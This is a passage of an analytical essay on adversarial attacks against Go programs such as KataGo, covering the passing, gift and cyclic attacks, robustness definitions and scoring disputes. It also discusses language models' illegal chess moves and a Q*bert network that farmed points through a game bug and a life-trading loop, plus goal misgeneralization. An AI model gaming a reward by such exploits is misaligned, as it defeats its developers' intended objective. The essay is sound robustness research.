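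The count depends on what qualifies as a similar position, and a small sample can miss rare ones. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen games contained such a position, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 per cent, by the calculation explained below. That would be about 170,000 of the 56.6 million games used to train Latest.

Adding the missing positions to the training data without changing the rules gives stronger evidence than counting them. After KataGo's developer did this for the gift attack, the same adversary stopped winning. This suggests that the network lacked useful examples, though another adversary might still exploit the same mistake.

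### Training a new attacker or a new victim

Blocking the disputed action is easy, but training a new attacker afterwards can take a lot of compute. The ban on early passes stopped the passing adversary, but that doesn't show why KataGo passed, since the ban would have stopped the attack whether it relied on a model flaw or a rule mismatch.

A new attacker has to find another way to win. If it succeeds without relying on a disputed rule, the victim has a model flaw, though not necessarily the one that caused the original losses. If it fails, it might still have succeeded with longer training. This procedure produced the cyclic adversary, which took roughly a hundred times as much computation to train as the passing adversary.

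The defence can also create a new weakness, as the ban on passing did in seki. Researchers should therefore also test the new attacker against the original victim. The cyclic adversary won 97.3 per cent of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, compared with 95.7 per cent against the altered version, so the ban can't explain its success.

Another test is whether the defence makes the victim weaker in general. The altered KataGo won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search, and 461 with 2,048 visits each. It was slightly weaker, but not nearly enough to explain losing almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

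The most direct test for a rule mismatch would be to train two versions of a program identically except for the rules, then attack both under the same evaluation rules. The mismatch would be the likely cause if attackers could beat only the version trained under other rules, but if they could beat both, the program would probably have a model flaw. Nobody appears to have done this for the attacks on KataGo, and it would take a lot of computing. Wang and colleagues estimate that the KataGo network Latest took at least 15,881 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, although Tseng and colleagues trained a new professional-level program in 563.

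Trying the attack on existing programs takes fewer resources. The cyclic adversary won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, even though it used KataGo's network to predict their moves. So the weakness isn't unique to KataGo. But Wang and colleagues don't say which rules the other two programs trained under, so these wins don't show whether the attack works across training rules.

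Tseng and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the training rules. They retrained KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence and, for simplicity, used only Tromp-Taylor rules instead of its usual mixture. A new cyclic adversary still won 59 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. But the retraining started from an existing KataGo network, so habits learned under other rules could have survived.

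An attack can fail on another program even if that program has the same flaw. KataGo's developer found that older KataGo networks also misjudged the positions that the gift attack creates. He thought the adversary had specialised in steering one particular network into them. A low win rate against an older network could therefore mean only that the adversary couldn't steer it into those positions.

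Testing across rules can also show whether a seemingly small rule difference matters. KataGo's documentation suggests that a network trained under simple ko should work unchanged in a program that bans sending-two-returning-one. The gift attack is a reason to doubt this, because it used such a ban to beat a network even though that network had trained with superko.

### Splitting the win rate

A single win rate doesn't show how many wins depend on the rules. To separate them, researchers can:

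1. Choose a set of reasonable rulesets before looking at the results. These should include the rules the victim trained under and those its users play by. Gomoku would not qualify.
2. Work out who would have won each game under each ruleset. This may require re-scoring, resumed play or, for a ko rule, a replay from the decisive move.
3. Report separately the wins that survive every ruleset, the wins that don't, and any that remain undecided.

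Suppose an adversary wins 950 of 1,000 games, and 900 of those games are wins under every reasonable ruleset. The other 50 are no longer wins when the players remove dead stones. Then 5 percentage points of the adversary's 95 per cent win rate depend on the choice of rules.

Now suppose researchers re-score 1,000 wins with the dead stones removed and none survives. The true share of surviving wins may still be above zero. If that share is p, the probability of finding no survivors in 1,000 independent wins is (1 − p)^1000. The one-sided 95 per cent upper limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5 per cent:

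p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

The upper limit is therefore about 0.3 per cent. When no wins survive, dividing 3 by the number checked approximates the limit, so 100 wins with no survivors would give about 3 per cent. If one of the 1,000 wins survived, the limit would rise to about 0.47 per cent.

These limits apply to the share of wins, not the share of all games. They assume that the games are independent and that someone has judged every final board correctly. If the 1,000 wins were ten different games repeated 100 times each, the limit would be about 26 per cent. And if the judge always misreads a certain kind of group, checking more games won't correct the error.

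Researchers should report the split alongside the victim's training rules, because a win that disappears after re-scoring can still come from a model flaw. Users can see from the split how much such a flaw matters under the rules they play by.

In the table, "not run" means that nobody appears to have published a result.

| Test | Passing attack | Gift attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the software | Partly run; a bug in the match code remains possible | Partly run; researchers closed a move-limit loophole | A human copied the attack and beat two different programs |
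| Re-score the games | Not run, apart from individual examples | Not run; wouldn't undo the effect of superko | Not run; some victims resigned before scoring |
| Resume play with a neutral player | Not run | Not run, including a replay under simple ko | Not run |
| Change only the rules input | Not run | Superko setting made no difference | Not run |
| Add search | No successful attack at 32 visits or more | Win rate falls steeply above 1,024 visits | Still wins 72 per cent at ten million visits |
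| Compare prediction with result | KataGo expects to win after its last move | Published for a sample game; KataGo wrongly expected to win | KataGo expects to win until shortly before the capture |
| Count similar training positions | Not run | Not run; adding positions stopped this adversary | Not run; KataGo's developer estimates that they are very rare |
| Block the action and train a new attacker | Led to the cyclic attack | Not run with a ban on gifts | No disputed action to block |
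| Attack systems trained under other rules | Not run | Not run | Some wins against other programs, but no controlled comparison of training rules |

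## Does the distinction hold in other games?

In the attacks on KataGo, two sides play a whole game under fixed rules, and one of them makes the losing choice. In some other experiments, researchers edit the board instead of playing against the AI. In one Atari game, the AI was the player that benefited from a fault. Language models sometimes lose without making a legal move.

### Adding useless stones to a Go board

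In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for Go positions that a strong program plays well until someone adds one or two stones that shouldn't matter. They tested KataGo and three other programs built like AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught player of Go, chess and shogi. They took positions from recorded games and added either one stone and a pass, or one black stone and one white stone, so the same player was still to move.

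In one example, KataGo, playing Black with 50 visits, found the move that kills a group of white stones. After the researchers added a stone on the top edge and another on the bottom edge, KataGo gave up the chance to kill the group and saved four of its own stones.

To check that the added stones really made no difference, the researchers used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. An altered board counted as a successful attack on KataGo's choice of move if it met these conditions:

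- Each added stone lay inside one player's territory and was worth about as much as a pass.
- The examiner's estimate of the chance of winning differed by at most 10 percentage points between the two boards.
- The target's move on the original board was sound, to within 15 points.
- Its move on the altered board changed the estimate by at least 50 points.
- The good move was still good on the altered board, and the bad move would also have been bad on the original one.

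Suppose the examiner gives Black an 80 per cent chance of winning on both boards. KataGo's first move keeps the chance at 80 per cent, but the move it chooses after the stones appear must cut Black's chance to 30 per cent or less.

An examiner built from the target's own network could make the same mistake as the target. Lan and colleagues reduced this risk by making the examiner also consider the best move from the original board.

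They tested KataGo with different amounts of search on 19 games that AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor, had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which adding one or two stones led KataGo to choose a losing move or give an evaluation that was wrong by at least 50 points.

| KataGo's visits | Losing move | Wrong evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 95% |
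| 10 | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 68% | 58% |

The abstract gives 58 per cent for losing moves at 50 visits, but the detailed results give that figure for incorrect evaluations. The sample is so small that 58 and 68 per cent differ by only two games, 11 versus 13.

An attack on a game succeeded if the researchers could find a single suitable board among that game's altered boards, which numbered about 600,000 on average. These percentages therefore don't mean that KataGo misplays most positions when someone adds a stone.

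Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. In 90 per cent of them, the players could see after brief thought that the added stones were meaningless. They also recognised every losing move made by a network without search, but only 70 per cent of those made by programs that searched. Lan and colleagues explain that search avoids the crudest errors, so the remaining ones are harder for people to recognise.

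KataGo's failure to kill the white group in the example is a mistake under any common way of counting, so the scoring rules can't explain it, and it looks like an unqualified model flaw. Wang and colleagues object that the altered history makes KataGo appear to have just wasted a turn. They add that an attacker who could force KataGo to play a particular move would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

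The history does seem to matter. Lan and colleagues found that many of the programs' mistakes came from relying too heavily on the last move. In the example, KataGo's network finds the killing move even without search if the most recent move in the history is a nearby white one. They also tried averaging the network's move probabilities over two histories, the real one and one that ended with different moves. Without search, this reduced the success rate of adding one stone from 84 to 58 per cent, and of adding up to two stones from 100 to 89 per cent.

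A losing move is still a mistake when the position has an odd history. Apart from bans on repetition, how the stones got there doesn't affect which move is best in Go. The objection makes more sense as a claim about which positions an opponent can bring about. KataGo would seldom create such a history in its own games, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't steer a program into these positions. But people also use KataGo to review amateur games, where pointless moves by both sides are common, so the flaw could matter to them even if no opponent could exploit it.

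Lan and colleagues, like the online critics of the passing attack, complain that KataGo would have won those games under realistic scoring. Each team accuses the other of an unrealistic test, but neither complaint shows that KataGo chose correctly. Lan and colleagues' positions are better evidence that KataGo can misjudge a board in a way people would care about, while the passing attack is better evidence that an opponent can make it lose a complete game under the stated rules.

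The method also worked on NoGo, a relative of Go in which captures are illegal and the first player without a legal move loses. There is no territory to count, so no one can dispute which stones are dead. Lan and colleagues attacked a network's choice of move on a 9-by-9 board and succeeded in 10 of 20 games. They counted an attack as successful only if a much weaker program, which had lost all 1,000 of its games against the network, could recognise the mistake. A program can therefore make mistakes that a far weaker player can see, even when the scoring is beyond dispute.

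### An attack with no published endings

Timbers and colleagues also trained adversaries against two Go agents built to AlphaZero's published design. One agent learned to evaluate positions from the game's final result, as AlphaZero did, and the other learned from its own evaluation 25 steps later.

Each victim used 800 visits. The adversaries won roughly 20 per cent of their games against the first agent and 40 per cent against the second. In ordinary play, the first agent won only 23.25 per cent of its games against the second, so a developer who picked the winner of that match would have picked the agent that was easier to exploit.

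Timbers and colleagues report that training the adversary in stages, against a victim that searched more at each stage, raised its win rate to around 90 per cent. Wang and colleagues interpret the same results as a win rate of 90 per cent against a victim without search and 65 per cent against one that used 800 visits. On either reading, the adversary won more often than it lost against a victim that Wang and colleagues think was at least as good as a top-200 professional.

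The main text of the paper doesn't explain how finished games were scored or how the adversary won. Timbers and colleagues say they followed AlphaZero's set-up except where they note a change. If the victims learned from games scored the same way as the test games, a rule mismatch is unlikely, and the losses reflect a model flaw. Users still might not mind the flaw if the adversary won by leaving dead stones on the board.

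A simple passing trick is less likely here because KataGo needed only 32 visits to reject its losing pass, and these victims had 800. This is weak evidence, since the victims were different programs from KataGo. Re-scoring the final boards would be a better test.

This question doesn't arise in poker, because every hand ends with an exact transfer of chips. Timbers and colleagues also attacked Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, and won about 1.26 big blinds per hand (the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). However, they played against a reconstruction of the 2016 version, which used data files from Slumbot's author, newer code and settings that he believed were the closest match. If the reconstruction plays differently from the original, some of its losses may not apply to the original.

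The estimate of exploitability also depends on which actions the attacker may take. Against the original Slumbot, an older method called local best response won 0.52 or 0.76 big blinds per hand, depending on which bets it could consider. When it could only check or call in the first two betting rounds, it won 4.02 or 3.76. Slumbot and the rules of poker were the same throughout. Removing options can't help a perfect attacker, so the earlier figures were low because the method chose badly when it had more options.

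### A million points in Q\*bert

In Q\*bert, an Atari game, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and avoids enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained networks to play it and seven other Atari games with a simple evolution strategy. In each round, they made 798 randomly altered copies of a network and let each copy play once. They then ranked the copies by game score alone and combined the top 50 into the network for the next round.

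One of the networks completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, seemingly at random. The game didn't move on to the second level. The platforms began to blink, and the score rose to nearly a million points before time ran out. Chrabaszcz and colleagues call this a bug but say they don't know its cause.

Here the AI exploits the fault, and there is no AI victim. The jumps can't be a blunder under the evaluation rules, because they raise the score that the experiment measures, so the table of explanations for a losing choice doesn't apply. The questions here are why the software gave out so many points and whether a player who earns them is good at Q\*bert.

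The fault could lie in the original game or in the emulator, the software that runs it on a modern computer. Researchers could find out which by replaying the same joystick inputs on an Atari console. If the points appeared there too, the network would have found a property of the game as sold, though probably not one its designers wanted.

Even this network couldn't trigger the fault reliably. It got a low score in 22 of its 30 test games, which differed only in their opening moments. Of the three networks trained with this method for the full time, the best averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050. Those figures are about what one would expect if it scored nearly a million points in eight games and little in the other 22. The other two networks averaged 16,673 and 5,137. The best average is therefore a badly misleading measure of skill at Q\*bert, and reporting the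 games with and without the fault separately would avoid this problem.

A second solution in the same experiments involved no programming error. The network waited for an enemy to come close, then jumped off the platform, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for a new life. The network then repeated the trick instead of finishing the level.

This is closer to the loophole in the gift attack, where an adversary learned to drag games out to the 900-move limit. In both cases the software ran as written, but the player pursued a result that few people would regard as the purpose of the game. The recorded Q\*bert score is accurate without any correction to the code, but anyone who wants a player that completes levels would have to reward it for completing them.

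### Is an illegal move a bad move?

Go programs such as KataGo choose from a list of legal moves. A language model writes its move as text, so it can propose an illegal move or write something the referee's software can't read. Whoever runs the test must decide how to handle these cases.

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes matches between ten of the strongest language models available in February 2026. The models played chess, two-player poker and Werewolf, a game of hidden roles in which players discuss whom to vote out. In chess, each model received the position and the earlier moves but no list of legal moves. After an illegal move, it received only a message that the move was invalid. *VAM* (2026), a study of training language models on chess, uses a similar rule.

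| Test | Game | What happens after repeated failures |
|---|---|---|
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Chess | The model loses after four failed attempts |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Poker | After a second illegal action in a row, the model checks, or folds if it faces a bet |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | Werewolf | The model forfeits its turn |
| *VAM* | Chess | The model forfeits the game after up to three attempts |

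The games themselves partly explain the difference in severity. Checking, folding and skipping a turn are legal actions in poker or Werewolf, so the software can substitute one and continue. Chess has no pass, and any move the software chose for the model would affect the game.

An illegal move that throws away a won or drawn game is a blunder under the rules of such a test, because the model could have played a legal move. But the laws of chess don't specify how many attempts a model gets, so the organisers choose the number. A model that usually finds a legal move on its fifth try would lose under the four-attempt rule but play on if more attempts were allowed.

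The forfeit also doesn't show which kind of error caused it. *LLM CHESS* (2025) reports that 54 of 76 models had games that ended abnormally. The software couldn't identify an action in 62.1 per cent of the faulty replies, and the other 37.9 per cent were readable but asked for an illegal move. Some models chose an illegal move even when given the list of legal moves.

A readable but illegal move suggests that the model has lost track of the board or doesn't apply the rules. An unreadable reply may contain a good move in the wrong format. If the instructions were clear, this is still a failure of the model, but it is poor evidence of how well the model plays chess. If the referee's software rejects a legal move because of a harmless variation in notation, the error is in the software. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues guard against this by accepting small variations, such as a missing symbol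 for check.

Forfeits can even distort a measure of move quality. *VAM* also reports average centipawn loss, which is how much each move worsens the player's position on average, in hundredths of a pawn, according to the chess engine Stockfish. A model that never plays a valid move can receive the worst possible value, although there are no moves to judge.

Suppose a model plays 100 games of chess. It wins 30, draws 10, loses 40 on the board and forfeits 20. With half a point for a draw, it scores 35 per cent. Leaving out the forfeits gives 35 points from 80 games, or about 44 per cent. If the model had won all the forfeited games, it would have scored 55 per cent, and if it had lost them all, it would still have scored 35 per cent.

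The 44 per cent figure isn't necessarily the fairest, because models may make more illegal moves in complicated positions, which they are also likely to lose. If researchers publish the number of forfeits, readers can work out the full range of possible figures. Researchers could narrow that range by using a chess engine to evaluate each position at the moment of the forfeit.

Giving a model a list of the legal moves changes what the test measures. In *ChessArena* (2025), a tournament of 1,218 games, the share of illegal moves rose significantly when models didn't get the list. A few models, including GPT-4.1, forfeited many games even with the list. A test without the list measures both whether a model can keep track of a position and whether it can choose a good move, which is fair if the testers disclose it.

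Illegal moves don't seem to explain all the differences between the models in *Game Arena*. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues used Stockfish to estimate each model's chance of winning as its games progressed. The models were roughly level at first, but in the middle of the game the strongest pulled ahead and the weakest steadily fell behind. Forfeits alone wouldn't produce this pattern, since Stockfish evaluated positions reached through legal moves.

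### Which rules did a language model learn?

Wu could estimate how many of KataGo's training games used a particular ruleset. A language model learns from text that may describe many versions of a game, and from any later training. Its developers may not know which version it learned, so the training rules column in the table of explanations is hard to fill in.

The instructions at the start of the game therefore matter more. Like KataGo's rules input, they specify which game to play, though the model may not apply them. In the poker matches, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues told the models to maximise their expected winnings. They explain that a model might otherwise reasonably play cautiously to protect its money, or try to be entertaining. If a model without this instruction folded too often, its losses might come from an unstated goal rather than bad poker.

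The researchers also changed the usual poker rules by revealing both players' private cards after every hand, even if someone had folded, so that the models could learn about their opponents faster. A model that plays as if its folded cards will stay secret could be following the ordinary rules correctly while losing under these. Calling that a model flaw would require knowing that the model had been told about the change.

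Some questions about chess have no right answer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) includes a position with a white pawn on White's first rank. Pawns start on the second rank and only move forward, so no legal game can reach this position. DeepSeek Chat rated it a certain win for White, Grok 4.1 Fast a 9.5-pawn advantage for White, GPT-5.1 a 2.5-pawn advantage for White, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 even. Stockfish also evaluated the position, giving White a 5.11-pawn advantage.

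The position is illegal and has no value under the rules of chess, so being closer to Stockfish's evaluation doesn't make GPT-5.1's answer more accurate than Claude's. The models can still fail the task by not reporting the error, because the answer format included a field for errors. Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected the position and correctly named the misplaced pawn. A test with positions like this can fairly score whether a model notices that they are illegal, as long as it doesn't compare the numerical evaluations.

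## What does each explanation imply for a claim about robustness?

A premature pass, a misjudged ko and an illegal chess move can all lead to a recorded loss. What the loss shows about robustness depends on which system lost, under which rules, and why. Exploitability is a useful guide because it measures how one player does in one game against the opponent best able to beat it.

If the cause is a **model flaw**, the adversary's win rate is a lower bound on the AI's exploitability in a game it trained for. The bound applies only to the rules and amount of search tested. For the passing attack, Wang and colleagues' results support the claim that KataGo's Latest network, playing without search under modified Tromp-Taylor rules, loses almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat. They don't support the same claim for KataGo with 32 visits, or for games in which the players remove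 dead stones before counting.

With a **rule mismatch**, the lower bound on exploitability is still valid for the game the referee scored, because exploitability depends on a player's moves and the rules, not on how the player learned. Suppose a program trained on human scoring enters a Tromp-Taylor tournament and keeps passing too early. It is exploitable there, and its developers should expect it to keep losing. But the results show only that its behaviour doesn't carry over to the new rules, not that it plays badly under the old ones. The developers may only need to correct a setting, or the program may need new training.

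With a **rule ambiguity**, the game has no agreed result, so exploitability is undefined until someone settles the rule, but researchers can still report a range for the adversary's win rate. If an adversary clearly wins 600 of 1,000 games and another 150 end in positions the rulebook doesn't settle, its win rate is between 60 and 75 per cent. Once someone settles the rule, a new test would be better than re-scoring the old games.

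If a **software error** caused the win, the result isn't evidence about the AI's judgement. It also doesn't show that the AI is robust, because the same attack might work once the error is fixed. Researchers can re-score the saved games if only the scoring code was wrong, but they have to play the games again if the bug changed the AI's moves.

### Three definitions of robustness

These conclusions leave open how bad a flaw must be before a system stops counting as robust. Tseng and colleagues propose three definitions of robustness, and each leads to a different judgment of the passing attack.

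They call a system *human-robust* if a person of ordinary skill could not improve on it by taking over some of its decisions. An all-knowing observer chooses when the person steps in, but the person gets no hindsight. The system fails if the person would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome, which in Go means winning a game the system would have lost. The definition applies to a stated set of opponents. Without that limit, every program would fail against a hypothetical opponent that is unbeatable but resigns whenever it detects a human.

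Suppose the observer hands the decision to a club player just before KataGo makes its losing pass. If she knows that dead stones will stay on the board, she captures them and wins, so KataGo without search isn't human-robust. If she assumes that the players will remove dead stones by agreement, she may pass and lose as KataGo did. The verdict therefore depends on whether knowing the test's rules counts as part of ordinary skill.

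The word "intentionally" matters too, because a beginner might defeat the passing attack by accident. Tseng and colleagues mention beginners who rush to capture stones that are already doomed. These players would become vulnerable to the attack after learning that the captures were unnecessary, so Tseng and colleagues don't count such lucky choices against the AI.

Their next definition, *training-compute robustness*, is the smallest amount of computation needed to train an adversary that wins at least a chosen share of games. The adversary may use no more computation per move than its victim. Researchers can find only an upper limit on this amount, because someone might always discover an attack that needs less. Even before anyone finds an attack, the amount needed to win half the games is at most the amount used to train the victim, since a copy of the victim would win half.

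Training the passing adversary took 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train Latest, which suggests very low robustness. But its 99.9 per cent win rate doesn't strictly meet the definition, because the adversary searched 600 visits per move and KataGo only one. The simple hand-written programs avoid this problem because they needed no search. They also needed no training, and they won every game against an older KataGo network playing without search, so by this definition that network's robustness at one visit is zero. The definition doesn't count the human effort of devising such a program, and Wang and colleagues based theirs on the trained adversary's play.

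The computation an attack needs also depends on how often the attacker has to win. In the cyclic attack on the version of KataGo that couldn't pass early, an adversary trained with 4.7 per cent of the computation used to train Latest won 64.6 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits. With 7.6 per cent of that computation, it won 94 per cent. Nearly doubling the computation again, to 14 per cent, raised the win rate only to 95.7 per cent.

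*Inference-compute robustness* is how quickly a system's results against an adversary improve as the system gets more computation during play. Tseng and colleagues compare this with the system's improvement against a copy of itself that has a fixed amount of search. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is about 325 Elo points stronger with 8 visits than without search. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would win about 87 per cent of games between the two.

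KataGo won only 12 per cent of games at 8 visits against the passing adversary that simulated its search, but it had recovered completely by 32 visits. But Tseng and colleagues judge a system overall by the adversary against which it recovers most slowly. KataGo does badly by that standard, because the cyclic adversary still won 72 per cent of its games at ten million visits.

| Definition | Passing attack at one visit | At 32 or more visits | If players remove dead stones |
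|---|---|---|---|
| A human would not avoid the loss | Fails, if the human knows the scoring rule | No failure found | No failure in the typical example games |
| Attackers need a lot of training | Very little needed, though the adversary searched more than KataGo | This attack gives no useful limit | This attack gives no useful limit |
| More search fixes the problem | Recovery is complete by 32 visits | Already recovered | Nothing to recover from in those games |

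The evidence from the gift attack is also mixed. The attack took little compute to train and relied on a mistake a human would avoid, but its victim recovered fairly well with more search.

### Does a win on a technicality matter?

People who agree about why KataGo lost can still disagree about whether it matters. Tony Wang, the first author of the attack paper, judged KataGo by the objective it was trained on. In an online reply, he called the passing attack a genuine exploit of the policy network that triggered "a failure that it was trained to avoid". Gleave, posting as ARGleave, conceded that people could reasonably see the attack as a little contrived, but he thought the interesting research question was why it existed.

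The trained objective has the advantage of being exact. KataGo's developers can write down how it scores a board, whereas its users want different things and may never have put them into words. Even if nobody likes the rules, it is useful to know if self-play can't reliably teach a program to win under rules this clear.

Other people judge a program by what its users want. One example is the view that KataGo was right to follow human custom. A more careful argument is that a repair could have drawbacks. A participant in an online discussion imagined a driver on a road covered with lifelike dolls and a few real children. A tired driver might hit a child, but driving schools don't prepare learners for such a road, because that would take attention away from more common dangers. The participant argued that training KataGo against the passing trick could likewise use up part of its network or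 make it annoyingly reluctant to pass, without improving its play in realistic games.

The ban on early passes had a drawback of this kind. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it makes KataGo play on in games that are clearly decided, which frustrates human opponents. Tseng and colleagues chose Go partly because playing well on average doesn't fundamentally conflict with playing well in the worst case. That is true if only winning counts, but people who play against KataGo for fun also care about when the game ends.

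Researchers should judge a training method by the objective it was given, but people deciding whether to rely on a program should look at what they want from it. A program can meet the first standard and fail the second, as the Q\*bert network did with its million-point trick. It can also do what its users want by mistake. KataGo's early pass suits a friendly game, but anyone who took it as evidence that KataGo understood the scoring would be unprepared for a tournament under Tromp-Taylor rules.

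### Had KataGo learned the wrong goal?

The idea that KataGo was playing to win by human scoring resembles what AI researchers call goal misgeneralization. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define it in *Goal Misgeneralization* as a robustness failure in which a program competently pursues an undesired goal that led to good results in training but leads to bad ones in new situations. It can happen even when the developers specified the goal correctly.

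*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an agent trained to collect a coin in a video game. During training, the agent received a reward only if it collected the coin, which was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level anyway.

An AI can also become incompetent in a new situation, which *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) calls capability misgeneralization. The same paper explains why more planning can help distinguish this from pursuing the wrong goal. Better planning should help an AI that has the right goal but plans badly, whereas it can make an AI with a biased idea of success pursue the wrong goal more effectively.

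KataGo stops making the losing pass when it searches, so the complete program doesn't seem to play for a win under human scoring. The network alone might have learned that goal, but nobody has shown that it did, so "capability failure" is the safer description.

The cyclic attack fits that description better. In a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post explaining the attack, KataGo's developer suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. This can give the right answer in a group that branches like a tree, but in a large ring the totals can travel all the way round, so the network counts the same liberties again and overestimates the group's safety. He estimated that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur in fewer than 0.1 per cent of games, so the faulty method would almost always work in training.

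The developer was more than 70 per cent confident in the general idea. It relied partly on KataGo being a convolutional network, in which each layer passes information only between neighbouring points. Tseng and colleagues later trained a Go program that used a vision transformer instead, and it lost 78 per cent of its games to a cyclic adversary at 65,536 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole explanation, though the shortage of examples might be.

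Even with a correct diagnosis, the distinction between a wrong goal and a lack of skill can be unclear. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) mentions a system that learned to associate rulers in medical images with malignant tumours. One could say that it competently pursued the wrong goal, or that it was bad at recognising cancer.

### What does "superhuman" mean?

When researchers call KataGo superhuman, they usually mean that it would beat the best human players in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues used games between programs to compare KataGo with another program, ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. From this, they estimated a rating of about 4,500 for KataGo with 512 visits, on a scale where the top human player had 3,845. By the Elo formula, KataGo would win about 98 per cent of its games against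 that player.

The estimate relies on Elo's assumption that each player has a single overall level of skill, which the adversaries' results contradict. The rating may still predict KataGo's results against opponents who play normally, but it is of little use for predicting results against an opponent trained to beat KataGo.

An average win rate can hide such an opponent almost completely. Suppose KataGo wins 98 per cent of its games against 999 players and 3 per cent against one attacker. If it plays everyone equally often, its overall win rate is still 97.9 per cent.

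Tencent's Go program FineArt is a real example of this gap. In Lantz's *go lives* interview, the speaker says that FineArt usually wins about 90 per cent of its casual online games against professionals, even after giving them a two-stone head start worth 18 or 19 points. Yet Tseng and colleagues list it among the programs vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Kellin Pelrine, who learned that attack from the adversary's games, won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot on KGS. He even won after giving the bot nine stones, a head start that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

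The post on the cyclic attack concluded from such results that there were probably no superhuman Go programs. One commenter objected that the humans had won with a strategy found by an expensive computer search. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers, and that the match score is what matters. The commenter thought it was less clear who had really won if someone first found a weakness by querying a copy of the opponent millions of times.

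The objection is a good reason not to credit Pelrine with discovering the strategy, but it doesn't excuse KataGo's losses. Pelrine had no computer assistance during the games, and KataGo still lost positions that much weaker players could have handled. It makes more sense to call KataGo superhuman in ordinary play and to report its worst-case results separately. CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* uses "superhuman" in much this way, for systems that usually surpass top professionals but do worse than an amateur in other situations. Tseng and colleagues reserve "consistently superhuman" for systems that are human-robust.

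### When an attack fails

A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness than a successful attack is of vulnerability. After KataGo's developers trained it on cyclic positions, the original cyclic adversary won none of 50 games against a network from May 2023 that used 32 visits. That would put this adversary's true win rate below about 6 per cent, but the limit doesn't apply to other adversaries. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

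Tseng and colleagues saw another misleading result during their nine rounds of attack and defence. The adversaries from three of the rounds did relatively poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which made those versions look more robust. The last adversary, which had trained for longer, beat every version. The researchers concluded that the three earlier adversaries had got stuck in training.

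Two attacks on the same system can also give very different results. Against the final version from those nine rounds, one separately trained adversary won only 4 per cent of its games at 4,096 visits, and further training had stopped helping. Anyone who had tried only that adversary would have thought the defence had worked, but the last adversary from the nine rounds won 59 per cent at the same setting.

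Failed attacks can be informative if researchers say how hard they tried. Wang and colleagues found that improving their attack took more computation after KataGo had trained on cyclic positions, and they think much more of this training might eventually make KataGo take too much computation to exploit. If several different attack methods failed despite large compute budgets, that would be evidence of high training-compute robustness, though it wouldn't prove that no attack could succeed with little compute.

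### What should an attack report state?

Researchers can avoid some disputes by defining a win clearly. *CheatBench* (2026), a set of tests for whether AI agents get rewards by cheating, includes Go positions that an agent plays against KataGo. It specifies the KataGo version and network and allows the agent at most eight moves per game. The agent wins only if KataGo resigns, so two passes can't produce a win and nobody has to decide which stones are dead.

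This rule also has drawbacks. An agent may reach a winning position without making KataGo resign within eight moves. Resignation normally depends on KataGo's own estimate of who is winning, which was badly wrong in the passing games. The rule works for a test that starts from favourable positions, but it would miss attacks in which KataGo's estimate never shows that it is losing.

For complete games, Wang and colleagues' final paper is a good example to follow because it gives the scoring rules, komi, network inputs and disabled options. The table lists the minimum an attack report should include, illustrated with the passing attack.

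| What to state | Passing attack against Latest |
|---|---|
| The exact rules of the test, including komi and how games end | Modified Tromp-Taylor with a komi of 6½; games end after two passes or once every point is settled |
| The rules used in training, and how often | A mixture; Wu estimated that "a few %" of the data used the test's rules, or up to 20 per cent with minor variations |
| The rules given to the network as input | The same as in the test |
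| The program version and both players' visits | Latest with no search; the adversary with 600 visits |
| Options turned off or changed | Human-style features, including friendly passing, turned off |
| The share of wins that depend on the ruleset | Not published |
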